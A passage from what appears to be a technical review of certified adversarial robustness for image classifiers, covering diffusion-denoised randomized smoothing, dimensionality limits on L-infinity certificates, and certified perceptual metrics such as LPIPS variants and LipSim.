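The weak point was the base classifier, which has to recognise photographs under heavy noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise in a typical pixel value is about half the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues instead used a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. The smoothing theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that, for ImageNet, Carlini and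 colleagues combined an existing diffusion model for 256 × 256 images with an existing classifier that had 88.6% accuracy on clean photographs.

Carlini and colleagues removed the noise in a single step instead of many, which is faster and avoids a build-up of errors. If the true noise is σε and the model's estimate is σε̂, the classifier receives

x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Whatever the model gets wrong about the noise stays in the picture, and more noise makes the leftover larger. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise whose leftover most confuses the classifier, then train the classifier on those images. They compared this with Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet, with and without further training on ordinary denoised images:

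| Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser and existing classifier | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Classifier trained further on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Classifier trained further on the most confusing noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

These figures come from only 100 photographs, so the 74% could be off by about nine points either way. The first row may also understate what Carlini and colleagues' method can do, because Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier and no noise level below 0.5. Less noise would probably improve the result at the smallest radius.

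It isn't clear which smoothing method is now best on ImageNet. DiffSmooth adds a little fresh noise to each denoised image several times and averages the classifier's confidence before the vote. Zhang and colleagues report that it certifies 53.0% of images at a radius of 1.5, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier method. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 56% is higher, but the difference is too small to mean much with 100 photographs, and they did not include DiffSmooth in their ImageNet comparison.

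On CIFAR-10, their method certifies 62.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed one, certifies 63.4% at 0.5. On MNIST, Consistency, which trains the base classifier to give the same answer for different noisy copies of an image, certifies 93.0% at 1.0.

The noise level limits the certified radius in all these results. With 10,000 noisy copies of each image, σ = 0.5 allows a radius of at most 1.6. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore needed σ = 1.0 to certify a radius of 2.0, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 79% to 68%.

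The other limit is computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with Cohen and colleagues' procedure takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Adding a denoiser makes certification much slower. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of one photograph and 11 seconds to classify them. At that speed, the whole validation set would take about 7,800 GPU-hours, even with a tenth as many copies of each photograph as Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses.

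Hu and colleagues also object that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. That chance has little effect on measured certified accuracy, however. Among 100 photographs, it would produce 0.1 false certificates on average, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty from testing so few.

### From digits to ImageNet

The table lists the strongest of these results. "Certain" means a deterministic proof, and "99.9%" means that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

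| Images | Size in pixels | Method | Guarantee | Distance and radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | Box training, Melis and colleagues | Certain | L-infinity 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | Smoothing, Consistency | 99.9% | L2 1.0 | 99.2% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | Box training, Melis and colleagues | Certain | L-infinity 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
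| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | Lipschitz network, SortNet | Certain | L-infinity 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | Certain | L2 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | Certain | L2 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | Smoothing, SmoothAdv | 99.9% | L2 0.5 | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.9% | L2 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
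| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | Box training, Melis and colleagues | Certain | L-infinity 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | Certain | L2 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 64 × 64 | Box training, De Palma | Certain | L-infinity 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet | not stated | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | Certain | L2 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
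| ImageNet | not stated | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | Certain | L2 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.9% | L2 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.9% | L2 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.9% | L2 2.0 | 68% | 40% |

At an L2 radius of 1.0, smoothing certifies more of ImageNet than of CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. This is partly because the ImageNet classifier was much larger and partly because the same L2 radius is less demanding on a larger image. The higher ImageNet figures therefore don't mean that ImageNet is easier to protect.

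### How far proofs trail attacks

Certified accuracy has caught up with accuracy under attack on MNIST, but not on photographs. Huang and colleagues report some of the strongest recent results for adversarial training, using up to 50 million generated pictures and pushing the classifier's internal values towards those of a diffusion model. Their best CIFAR-10 network has 95.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 72.0% under attack at L-infinity 8/255. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% is 32 points below that accuracy under attack. The gap may be slightly wider, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

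The demand for a proof accounts for only a small part of that gap. When Melis and colleagues trained the same small network both ways, it had 42.0% accuracy under attack after adversarial training and 35.8% certified accuracy after certified training, a difference of about six points. The other 30 points, from 42.0% to 72.0%, came from larger networks, generated images and better training. It is uncertain whether box training could benefit as much, because boxes widen with every added layer.

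The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is smaller for L2 distance. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 0.5, the adversarially trained network in Chen and colleagues' tests had 84.8% accuracy under attack, compared with certified accuracies of 63.4% for SmoothAdv and 70.7% for the noised diffusion classifier. On ImageNet at an L2 distance of 2.0, Huang and colleagues' best network had 55.8% accuracy under attack, while smoothing certifies about 40%. They trained that network against L-infinity attacks, so one trained against L2 attacks would probably have higher accuracy here.

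### Which methods carried over

Smoothing has transferred best to full-size photographs. At an L2 radius of 0.5, it certifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet. It classifies 79% of unaltered photographs correctly, about ten points below the 88.6% that Carlini and colleagues' classifier reaches without any noise. Smoothing takes several minutes of computation per photograph, and its guarantee is just short of certain.

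At small radii, smoothing even competes with box training in L-infinity distance. Changing every value of a 256 × 256 colour photograph by 1/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74, so a certified L2 radius of 2.0 covers every L-infinity change of up to 1/255. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 40% certified accuracy at L2 radius 2.0 therefore guarantees at least 40% at L-infinity radius 1/255. De Palma's box training reached 14.1% at the same L-infinity radius, on smaller images and with a much smaller network. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers every L-infinity change of up to 2/255, so SmoothAdv's 63.4% is close to box training's 65.1%.

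Lipschitz networks transferred to CIFAR-10 at small radii with little loss of accuracy once they were also trained on generated images. On ImageNet, they certify about 41% of photographs with certainty at a radius of 0.14, but they mislabel 43% of unaltered photographs. At a radius of 1.0, smoothing certifies nearly three times as many photographs as Lipschitz networks do. Doubling the size of a Lipschitz network adds less than two percentage points, so size alone is unlikely to close that gap.

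Box training transferred least well. It barely reduces accuracy on digits at a perturbation radius of 0.3, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the resulting classifier mislabels almost half of the unaltered images.

RobustBench uses an L-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues' best network keeps 56.4% accuracy under attacks within that limit. An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1 to cover the same limit on a 224 × 224 photograph, and none of these methods has certified ImageNet photographs at close to that radius.

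## Do the many pixels of a photograph limit what can be certified?

No method has certified full-size photographs at the L-infinity perturbation sizes common in attacks, and the number of pixels is one possible reason. Some researchers have proved that small changes can fool every classifier in high dimensions, but their proofs rest on doubtful assumptions about images. The limits proved without such assumptions apply only to randomized smoothing.

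### Why every label has a neighbour

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generative model, in which a smooth function g turns a code z of n independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. Any classifier of the images then also divides the codes into regions, one for each label.

Their proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of codes has probability Φ(a), then whatever the set's shape, the codes within a distance t of it have probability at least Φ(a + t). For a set with probability 50%, a is 0, so at least 84% of all codes are within a distance of 1 and at least 98% are within 2.

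A distance of 2 is short when a code has many dimensions, because a typical code of n numbers is about √n from the origin. When n is 100, 2 is a fifth of that length, and when n is 10,000, it is a fiftieth. If a classifier uses two labels equally often, at least 95% of codes are within 2 of a code with the other label. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, which means that nearly all the probability lies close to any set whose own probability is not tiny.

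Fawzi and colleagues also need nearby codes to produce nearby images. In the simplest case, g has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the code by η/L changes the image by at most η. The share of images that receive another label after some change of size η or less is then at least

Σ over labels i of [ Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ) ]

where Φ(aᵢ) is the combined probability of all the labels other than i. With two equally common labels, at least half the images are within 0.67L of a different label. With ten, the distance falls to 0.36L.

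This formula depends on how many numbers the code has and how abruptly the image changes with them. The number of pixels does not appear in it. Enlarging every image by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block multiplies L by seven, but it also multiplies all distances between images by seven.

The theorem covers any classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if only large changes can fool people, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very long code.

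### From the theorem to actual images

Fawzi and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early image generator, on CIFAR-10 with a code of 100 numbers and estimated its smoothness. For at least a quarter of the generated pictures, the bound guarantees that some change no larger than a tenth of the picture's L2 length will fool a classifier. If a picture's values are typically around 0.5, its length is about 28, so a tenth is 2.8, well above the usual limit of 0.5. Changes of 0.2% of the length fooled an adversarially trained network on a quarter of the pictures, so the theorem did not rule out a classifier 50 times as robust.

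The bound is weaker still for real images. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the limit on the average smallest perturbation rises by δ, the average distance between generated and real images under the best possible matching. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image sideways by one pixel can change it by an L2 distance of about 2, so δ could easily exceed 0.5 even for a good generator.

A single smooth generator for all classes is also a questionable model. If it can draw both a 3 and an 8, some codes between the two must produce images halfway between them, and the label must change somewhere in between. Real handwriting contains few such intermediate digits. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, estimated L at 27 for an MNIST generator of this kind. About 9% of its images would then be within 1.5 of a different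 label for any classifier, by the formula above.

Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each class its own generator, which removes the path between classes. The proof then has to start from the classifier's existing mistakes. If a classifier mislabels a share α of a class, the share it mislabels after the worst change of size up to ε is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L )

less a small allowance for codes where the estimate of L fails. With α = 5% and ε = L, this is 26%, so robust accuracy on that class is at most 74%. With no mistakes at all, the formula gives zero and the theorem sets no limit.

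They applied this formula to generated images of digits and of ten ImageNet classes. They also trained networks on these images, so the limits and the measured accuracies are for the same data.

| Generated images | L2 distance | Theoretical limit on robust accuracy | Best trained network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 3.0 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
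| Ten ImageNet classes | 1.0 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3.0 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limits assume an error rate of at least 1.5% on every digit and 15% on every ImageNet class, close to the best networks' error rates on unaltered images. At a distance of 3.0, the theorem lowers the maximum accuracy of such a classifier on the ImageNet classes only from 85% to about 80%. The best network's accuracy fell by more than 55 points, so concentration of measure explains little of its fragility.

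The estimates of L come from random sampling, which can miss the steepest places. Missing them does not weaken the conclusion, because a larger L would raise the limits further. But a high limit does not show that a classifier can reach it.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy under attack, by attacking the networks only with images that the generators can produce. Accuracy was much higher under these attacks than under unrestricted ones, and on the ImageNet classes it was close to the theoretical limit. In principle, some classifier can do at least this well under all attacks, because one could keep the network's answers on generated images and correct them on all others. The estimate may be too high, though, because these attacks were difficult to optimise. Zhang and colleagues also shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, so they did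 not test full-size photographs.

Other impossibility proofs make different assumptions. According to Zhang and colleagues, one places the data on two concentric spheres, another directly assumes that the data are concentrated in the mathematical sense, and a third assumes that no image is much more probable than it would be under a uniform distribution. Fetaya and colleagues' example of a nearly perfect but fragile model has a similar geometry. None of these proofs came with evidence that real photographs are distributed as the proofs assume.

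*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) discusses the opposite possibility, that the images of each class occupy small regions of pixel space. If they do, the assumptions behind the impossibility results would be false, but robustness still would not be guaranteed. A stronger condition, which also requires the classes to be well separated, would guarantee robustness, but checking it for natural images is generally intractable.

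### How far apart are the classes?

Separation is easy to measure in a finite dataset. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). They gave their networks the Restricted ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels.

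| Dataset | Attack limit | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 23 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels.

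If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is correct on every image and keeps its label under any change smaller than r. The proof is the same as for the ABS certificate, with a distance of 0 to the image's own class. On CIFAR-10, this gives a radius of 27 levels, more than three times the usual limit of 8.

The classifier in this proof needs access to every member of each class, including the test images. With only the training images to compare against, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which mislabels most CIFAR-10 images.

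The existence of a robust classifier implies little about whether one can be learned, as a check by Yang and colleagues shows. They assigned random labels to the images and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different random labels were 0.125 apart, still about four times the attack limit. By the same theorem, a perfectly robust classifier exists for those labels, although nobody could learn to predict a random label on a new picture. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was nearly the same for real labels (0.479) as for random ones (0.476), largely because photographs are far apart whatever they show. Real labels made more difference on MNIST (0.990 against 0.902).

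Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks kept 99.99% accuracy under attacks of size 0.031, so an ordinary network can represent a function that is robust on all these pictures. An adversarially trained network without that access had about 93% accuracy under attack on its training pictures but only 44% on the test pictures, so the obstacle was generalizing from the 50,000 training pictures, not fitting them.

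They narrowed this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. For one variant of adversarial training, the gap fell from 43 points to 26. Most of that drop came from lower accuracy on the training pictures, while accuracy on test pictures under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) offers a reason why robust training might reduce accuracy even where a robust classifier exists. The paper constructs data with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones. Combining the weak features gives very high accuracy, but an attacker can shift all of them slightly at once. Any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on these data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap, unlike those in the image datasets. Their reply does not rule out the paper's more general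 point that a network may depend on fragile features of photographs and lose accuracy when training stops it from using them.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a finite sample cannot show that the classes stay apart among all possible images. They measured only L-infinity distance. The L2 distance between two images is never smaller than their L-infinity distance, but for CIFAR-10 this alone guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.106.

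### The √d penalty in randomized smoothing

The strongest dimension limits concern smoothing in L-infinity distance. Changing all d values of an image by ε produces an L2 distance of ε√d, so the L-infinity radius from Gaussian smoothing is its L2 radius divided by √d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, write it as

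R∞ = σ / (2√d) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The table uses the earlier example of σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, which gives an L2 radius of 1.16. The last two columns show what an L-infinity radius of 8/255 would require.

| Image | d | √d | L-infinity radius, in levels out of 255 | L2 radius needed for 8/255 | σ needed for 8/255, with the same vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 | 10.6 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
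| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 55.4 | 5.4 | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 388 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 5.2 |

For the full-size photograph, the noise in each value would have to be about five times the range from black to white, and the base classifier would still have to recognise 99% of the noisy copies.

Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances. Kumar and colleagues showed that independent noise of any shape has the same problem. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the values. With σ = 0.5, the noise in the sum for a full-size photograph has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 388 = 194, because most of the individual errors cancel. A shift of 0.003 in every value accumulates instead, moving the sum by 451, or 2.33 standard deviations, which turns a vote of 99% into a tie.

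By this argument, no independent, symmetric noise with the same σ and the same vote can certify more than about three times the Gaussian radius, or 2.3 levels for the photograph. For uniform noise, the limit is only 0.003 levels. A different noise might still help if networks could recognise images better under it, but when Kumar and colleagues retrained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with noise of several shapes, the vote depended on σ and hardly at all on the shape.

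In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extended the result to noise that is correlated between pixels. They proved that, for a fixed L-infinity radius and a fixed lead in the vote, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values. Smoothing therefore cannot do much better than dividing the L2 radius by √d. They did not try to optimise the constants in their theorem, so it is more informative about how fast the noise must grow with d than about how much noise a particular photograph needs.

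Both theorems concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier, including one that only adds up pixel values. Kumar and colleagues note that a method that uses more information than the vote shares could certify larger radii. Box training and SortNet use the network itself to compute their guarantees, so the theorems do not limit them.

### Does a larger image tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. Under the same noise, an object is easier to recognise in a 224 × 224 image than in a 56 × 56 copy, because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of the larger image reduces the noise by a factor of four. A classifier that works on the smaller copy can therefore tolerate four times as much noise on the larger image. The L2 radius then grows by a factor of four, as √d does, and the L-infinity radius stays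 the same.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed that this works when only the resolution changes. They shrank CIFAR-10 pictures to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels and trained a classifier for each size. At a low noise level, the larger pictures had larger certified radii even after the √d penalty.

The advantage largely disappeared when they compared CIFAR-10 with full-size ImageNet photographs. At the same noise level, the L2 radii were not much larger on ImageNet, so the L-infinity radii shrank almost as fast as 1/√d. People use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail. Averaging blocks of pixels can erase the difference between two breeds of dog, though it may leave a truck recognisable.

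Better denoisers have not removed the penalty. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' later results, the median certified L2 radius was about twice as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. But their ImageNet photographs were 256 × 256 pixels, eight times as wide and as tall as CIFAR-10 pictures, so √d was also eight times as large. Dividing the L2 radius by √d gives an L-infinity radius about a quarter as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

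The dimension d does not directly restrict L2 certificates in this way. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the certified L2 radius that contains a factor of 5/√d, and describes the certified radius as shrinking with dimension. But the bound is also multiplied by the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so √d cancels and the limit is roughly 5σ for any number of pixels.

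Kumar and colleagues suggested letting the noise depend on the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that this is valid if the noise level is constant within each certified region, and reports good results at both small and large radii. But the certificate is still an L2 radius from Gaussian noise, so converting it to L-infinity means dividing by √d.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead adds the noise after projecting the images into fewer dimensions, which discards directions in which they vary little. This protects against changes in the discarded directions. It probably does not help with the worst L-infinity change in Kumar and colleagues' proof, which brightens every pixel by the same amount. Overall brightness is one of the main ways in which photographs differ, so the projection would keep it.

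## Can a certificate use a distance closer to human vision?

The limits on smoothing in L-infinity distance come from measuring changes pixel by pixel, and pixel distances often don't match human judgements of which photographs look alike. Some researchers have therefore certified classifiers using a distance learned from those judgements. Others certify against particular changes, such as rotating or brightening the photograph, without using a distance between images.

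### How LPIPS compares two images

The best-known learned distance is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), one of the distances inside trained networks that Zhang, Isola and colleagues compared with human judgements. Each layer of such a network has a grid of positions, with a list of numbers called features at each position. LPIPS rescales every list to length 1 and multiplies the differences between the two images' lists by weights fitted to human judgements, before squaring them and adding them up:

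d(x, y) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ĝ_l(x) − ĝ_l(y)) ‖²

Here ĝ_l is the rescaled list at layer l and position (h, w), H_l × W_l is the grid size, w_l is the list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number.

Suppose one position has two features, both with a weight of 1. If one image gives (3, 4) and another gives (4, 3), rescaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. An image that gives (6, 8) is at distance zero from the first image at this position, because rescaling keeps only the proportions.

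### Fooling the metric

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can look for images on which it gives a wrong distance. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, attacked it on 30 photographs, both to make the distance large for images that look alike and to make it small for images that look different.

To find different-looking pictures with a small LPIPS distance, they first added slight noise to a photograph and measured the noisy copy's LPIPS distance from the original. Within that distance, they then searched for the image closest to a completely different photograph. The results looked nothing like the original, and their L2 distance from it was about 16 times that of the noisy copy. To find similar-looking pictures with a large LPIPS distance, they maximized the LPIPS distance while keeping the L2 distance small. Changes that were hard to see raised LPIPS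 to 3.1 times the average distance between two unrelated photographs in their set, or 1.7 times with a different underlying network.

If pictures of something else lie within a small certified LPIPS distance of an image, the classifier must give them that image's label, which is wrong for them. The certificate also doesn't cover any invisible change that moves the image beyond that distance.

Kettunen and colleagues fixed this with E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many random versions of the two images. It shifts, flips, shrinks and recolours both images in the same way, and switches off a random 1% of the network. Even when the attack accounted for these random changes, it could move an image only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, down from 16 times, and the invisible changes reached 0.63 times the average distance between photographs. Agreement with human judgements stayed at about 69%.

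The repair was only partial. Ghildyal and Liu took comparisons on which all the human judges agreed and altered one of the two candidate images to try to reverse each metric's choice. LPIPS agrees with people more often than plain L2 distance does, but it is easier to manipulate. Changes of at most about 4 levels out of 255 reversed 78% of the correct choices made by one version of LPIPS, but only 24% of those made by L2. Images altered to reverse LPIPS's choices also reversed up to 33% of E-LPIPS's correct choices, compared with 12% of L2's, even though the attack used no information about E-LPIPS or L2.

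Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, made nearly imperceptible changes to photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using an L-infinity limit of 0.05. These changes moved nearly all the photographs more than 0.5 away from their originals in LPIPS, a distance above which people can see a difference, according to earlier work that they cite. They then retrained LPIPS on adversarially perturbed images to produce R-LPIPS. For patches distorted by neural networks, an attack with a limit of 8/255 lowered agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

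R-LPIPS also stayed far below 0.5 when the 0.05 attack was repeated against it. This is weaker evidence, because the two metrics may have different scales, and a metric that gave every pair of images a small distance would pass the same test. All the evidence for E-LPIPS and R-LPIPS comes from attacks, so neither metric has a proven bound on its errors.

### Prototypes compared by their features

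A proof can use LPIPS as its distance even though the metric is unreliable. Brau and colleagues define the Lipschitz condition for any two spaces with a distance, so a margin certificate can use an input distance other than pixel distance, as long as the classifier's scores change slowly with respect to it. One way to ensure this is to give the classifier only the features that LPIPS compares.

Voráček and Hein certified a prototype classifier using a modified version of LPIPS, a perceptual distance. They left out the weights fitted to human judgements and took the square root, which makes it an ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of features. The square root matters because squared distances can violate the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4.

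Their prototypes are lists of features. The certified radius is again half the difference between the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class and the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class, now measured in LPIPS. As on MNIST, Voráček and Hein enlarged this radius by using the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes. They enlarged it further by using the fact that the rescaled feature list of a real image has a fixed norm and no negative entries.

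The classifier correctly labeled 80.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 48.6% for an earlier prototype classifier that compares pixels. A certificate built from differences of distances can therefore work on small photographs if the distance predicts the class well enough.

Voráček and Hein's classifier had a certified accuracy of 40.5%. They quote an accuracy of 9.8% under attack for a network trained against LPIPS-limited attacks. Ghazanfari and colleagues list that 9.8% at an LPIPS limit of 0.5, so the 40.5% presumably uses the same radius. The strongest attack Voráček and Hein tried left their classifier with 70.3% accuracy. Some of the 30-point gap between this and the certified accuracy probably arises because the proof has to cover lists of features that no actual image produces.

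The same classifier had almost no protection against ordinary pixel attacks:

| Limit on the change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| L-infinity 1/255 | 49% |
| L-infinity 2/255 | 23% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 2% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 0% |
| L2 0.14 | 51% |
| L2 0.25 | 29% |
| L2 0.5 | 5% |
| L2 1.0 | 0% |

These results are consistent with the certificates. Changes of up to 8/255 fooled the classifier on every picture, including the 40.5% with certificates, so the changes to certified pictures must have moved them further in LPIPS than their certified radii. A change that people barely notice is large in LPIPS, which is the second failure that Kettunen and colleagues had found. Voráček and Hein had hoped that robustness in LPIPS would extend to other distances, because networks trained against LPIPS-limited attacks had also resisted other kinds of attack. They leave open whether it generally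 does.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of perceptual metric. One network's accuracy fell from 9.8% to 0.2% when Ghazanfari and colleagues limited the attack by R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS, keeping the limit at 0.5. The same limit may allow larger image changes under R-LPIPS, but they describe these changes as still invisible.

A bound on how fast the features change with the pixels would rule out the second failure. Khan and colleagues trained their prototype classifier towards such a bound, without proving that it held. This let the classifier keep about 53% accuracy on MNIST under L-infinity attacks of 0.20, which almost completely defeated the unconstrained versions.

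### A metric with a known Lipschitz constant

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built the bound into the metric. They started from DreamSim, a metric that combines the features of three large networks and matches people's judgements of similarity much better than LPIPS does. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate DreamSim's features on ImageNet photographs, then adjusted it using NIGHT, a collection of human judgements about which of two images is closer to a third.

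LipSim rescales each image's features f(x) to length 1 and calculates

d(x, y) = 1 − f(x)·f(y)

where the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Changing x by δ moves its features by at most ‖δ‖₂. Because f(y) has length 1, the product changes by no more than that, so

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The metric can also be certified as a judge of similarity. If it rates x₁ as closer to x than x₀ is, no change to x can reverse that choice within an L2 radius of

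R = (d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

For example, if the distances are 0.5 and 0.3 and the features of the two candidates are 0.8 apart, the radius is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. This is the exact formula for two fixed prototypes, which here are the candidates' features. The two formulas are equivalent because the squared Euclidean distance between two lists of Euclidean length 1 is twice d. Dividing the radius by the network's Lipschitz constant, here 1, converts it from feature space to pixel space.

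The table shows how often each metric agreed with people on NIGHT, before and after an attack on the image to be matched.

| Metric | Unaltered | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 2.0 | L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

The Lipschitz constraint lowers agreement on unaltered images by over ten points, but LipSim does far better under every attack. The proof covers far fewer comparisons than LipSim gets right under attack. For the same version of LipSim, the share of comparisons that are both correct and certified is 62.9% at a radius of 0.14 and 11.2% at 0.42. Training for larger margins raised the share at 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered agreement on unaltered images to 82.9%.

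LipSim's bound on the distance itself is also loose. Its Lipschitz constant guarantees that an attack of L2 size 1.0 cannot produce a distance above 0.5, but the distances measured under attack were close to zero. The guaranteed limit is only slightly lower than the average distance of about 0.6 that DreamSim measured between photographs and their originals under the same attack.

LipSim's guarantee covers only one of the two failures. It limits how far a small change in the pixels can move an image in the metric, but it doesn't stop the metric from placing two very different pictures close together. A metric that gave every pair a distance of zero would satisfy the same bound. The certified radius is still an L2 distance between pixels, so LipSim makes a perceptual metric more reliable without replacing L2 in the certificate.

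Metrics without a proof of robustness have since outperformed LipSim. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that features from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a large network trained on images and captions, outperform LipSim and R-LPIPS. After further training on human judgements, the models are competitive with DreamSim on unaltered images and robust to attacks.

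The failure that LipSim leaves open also occurs in ordinary networks. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty images whose features closely match those of chosen photographs. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded for 94% of the images with CLIP and 83% with DINOv3, another large image network. After JPEG compression, the rates fell to 14% and 0%. However, a certificate has to hold for every image within its radius, even if compression would break the match.

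### Guarantees about what comes out

A perceptual distance can also measure how much a network's output changes when that output is an image. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) adapts randomized smoothing to such networks. A majority vote makes no sense for them because each noisy copy of the input may produce a slightly different image.

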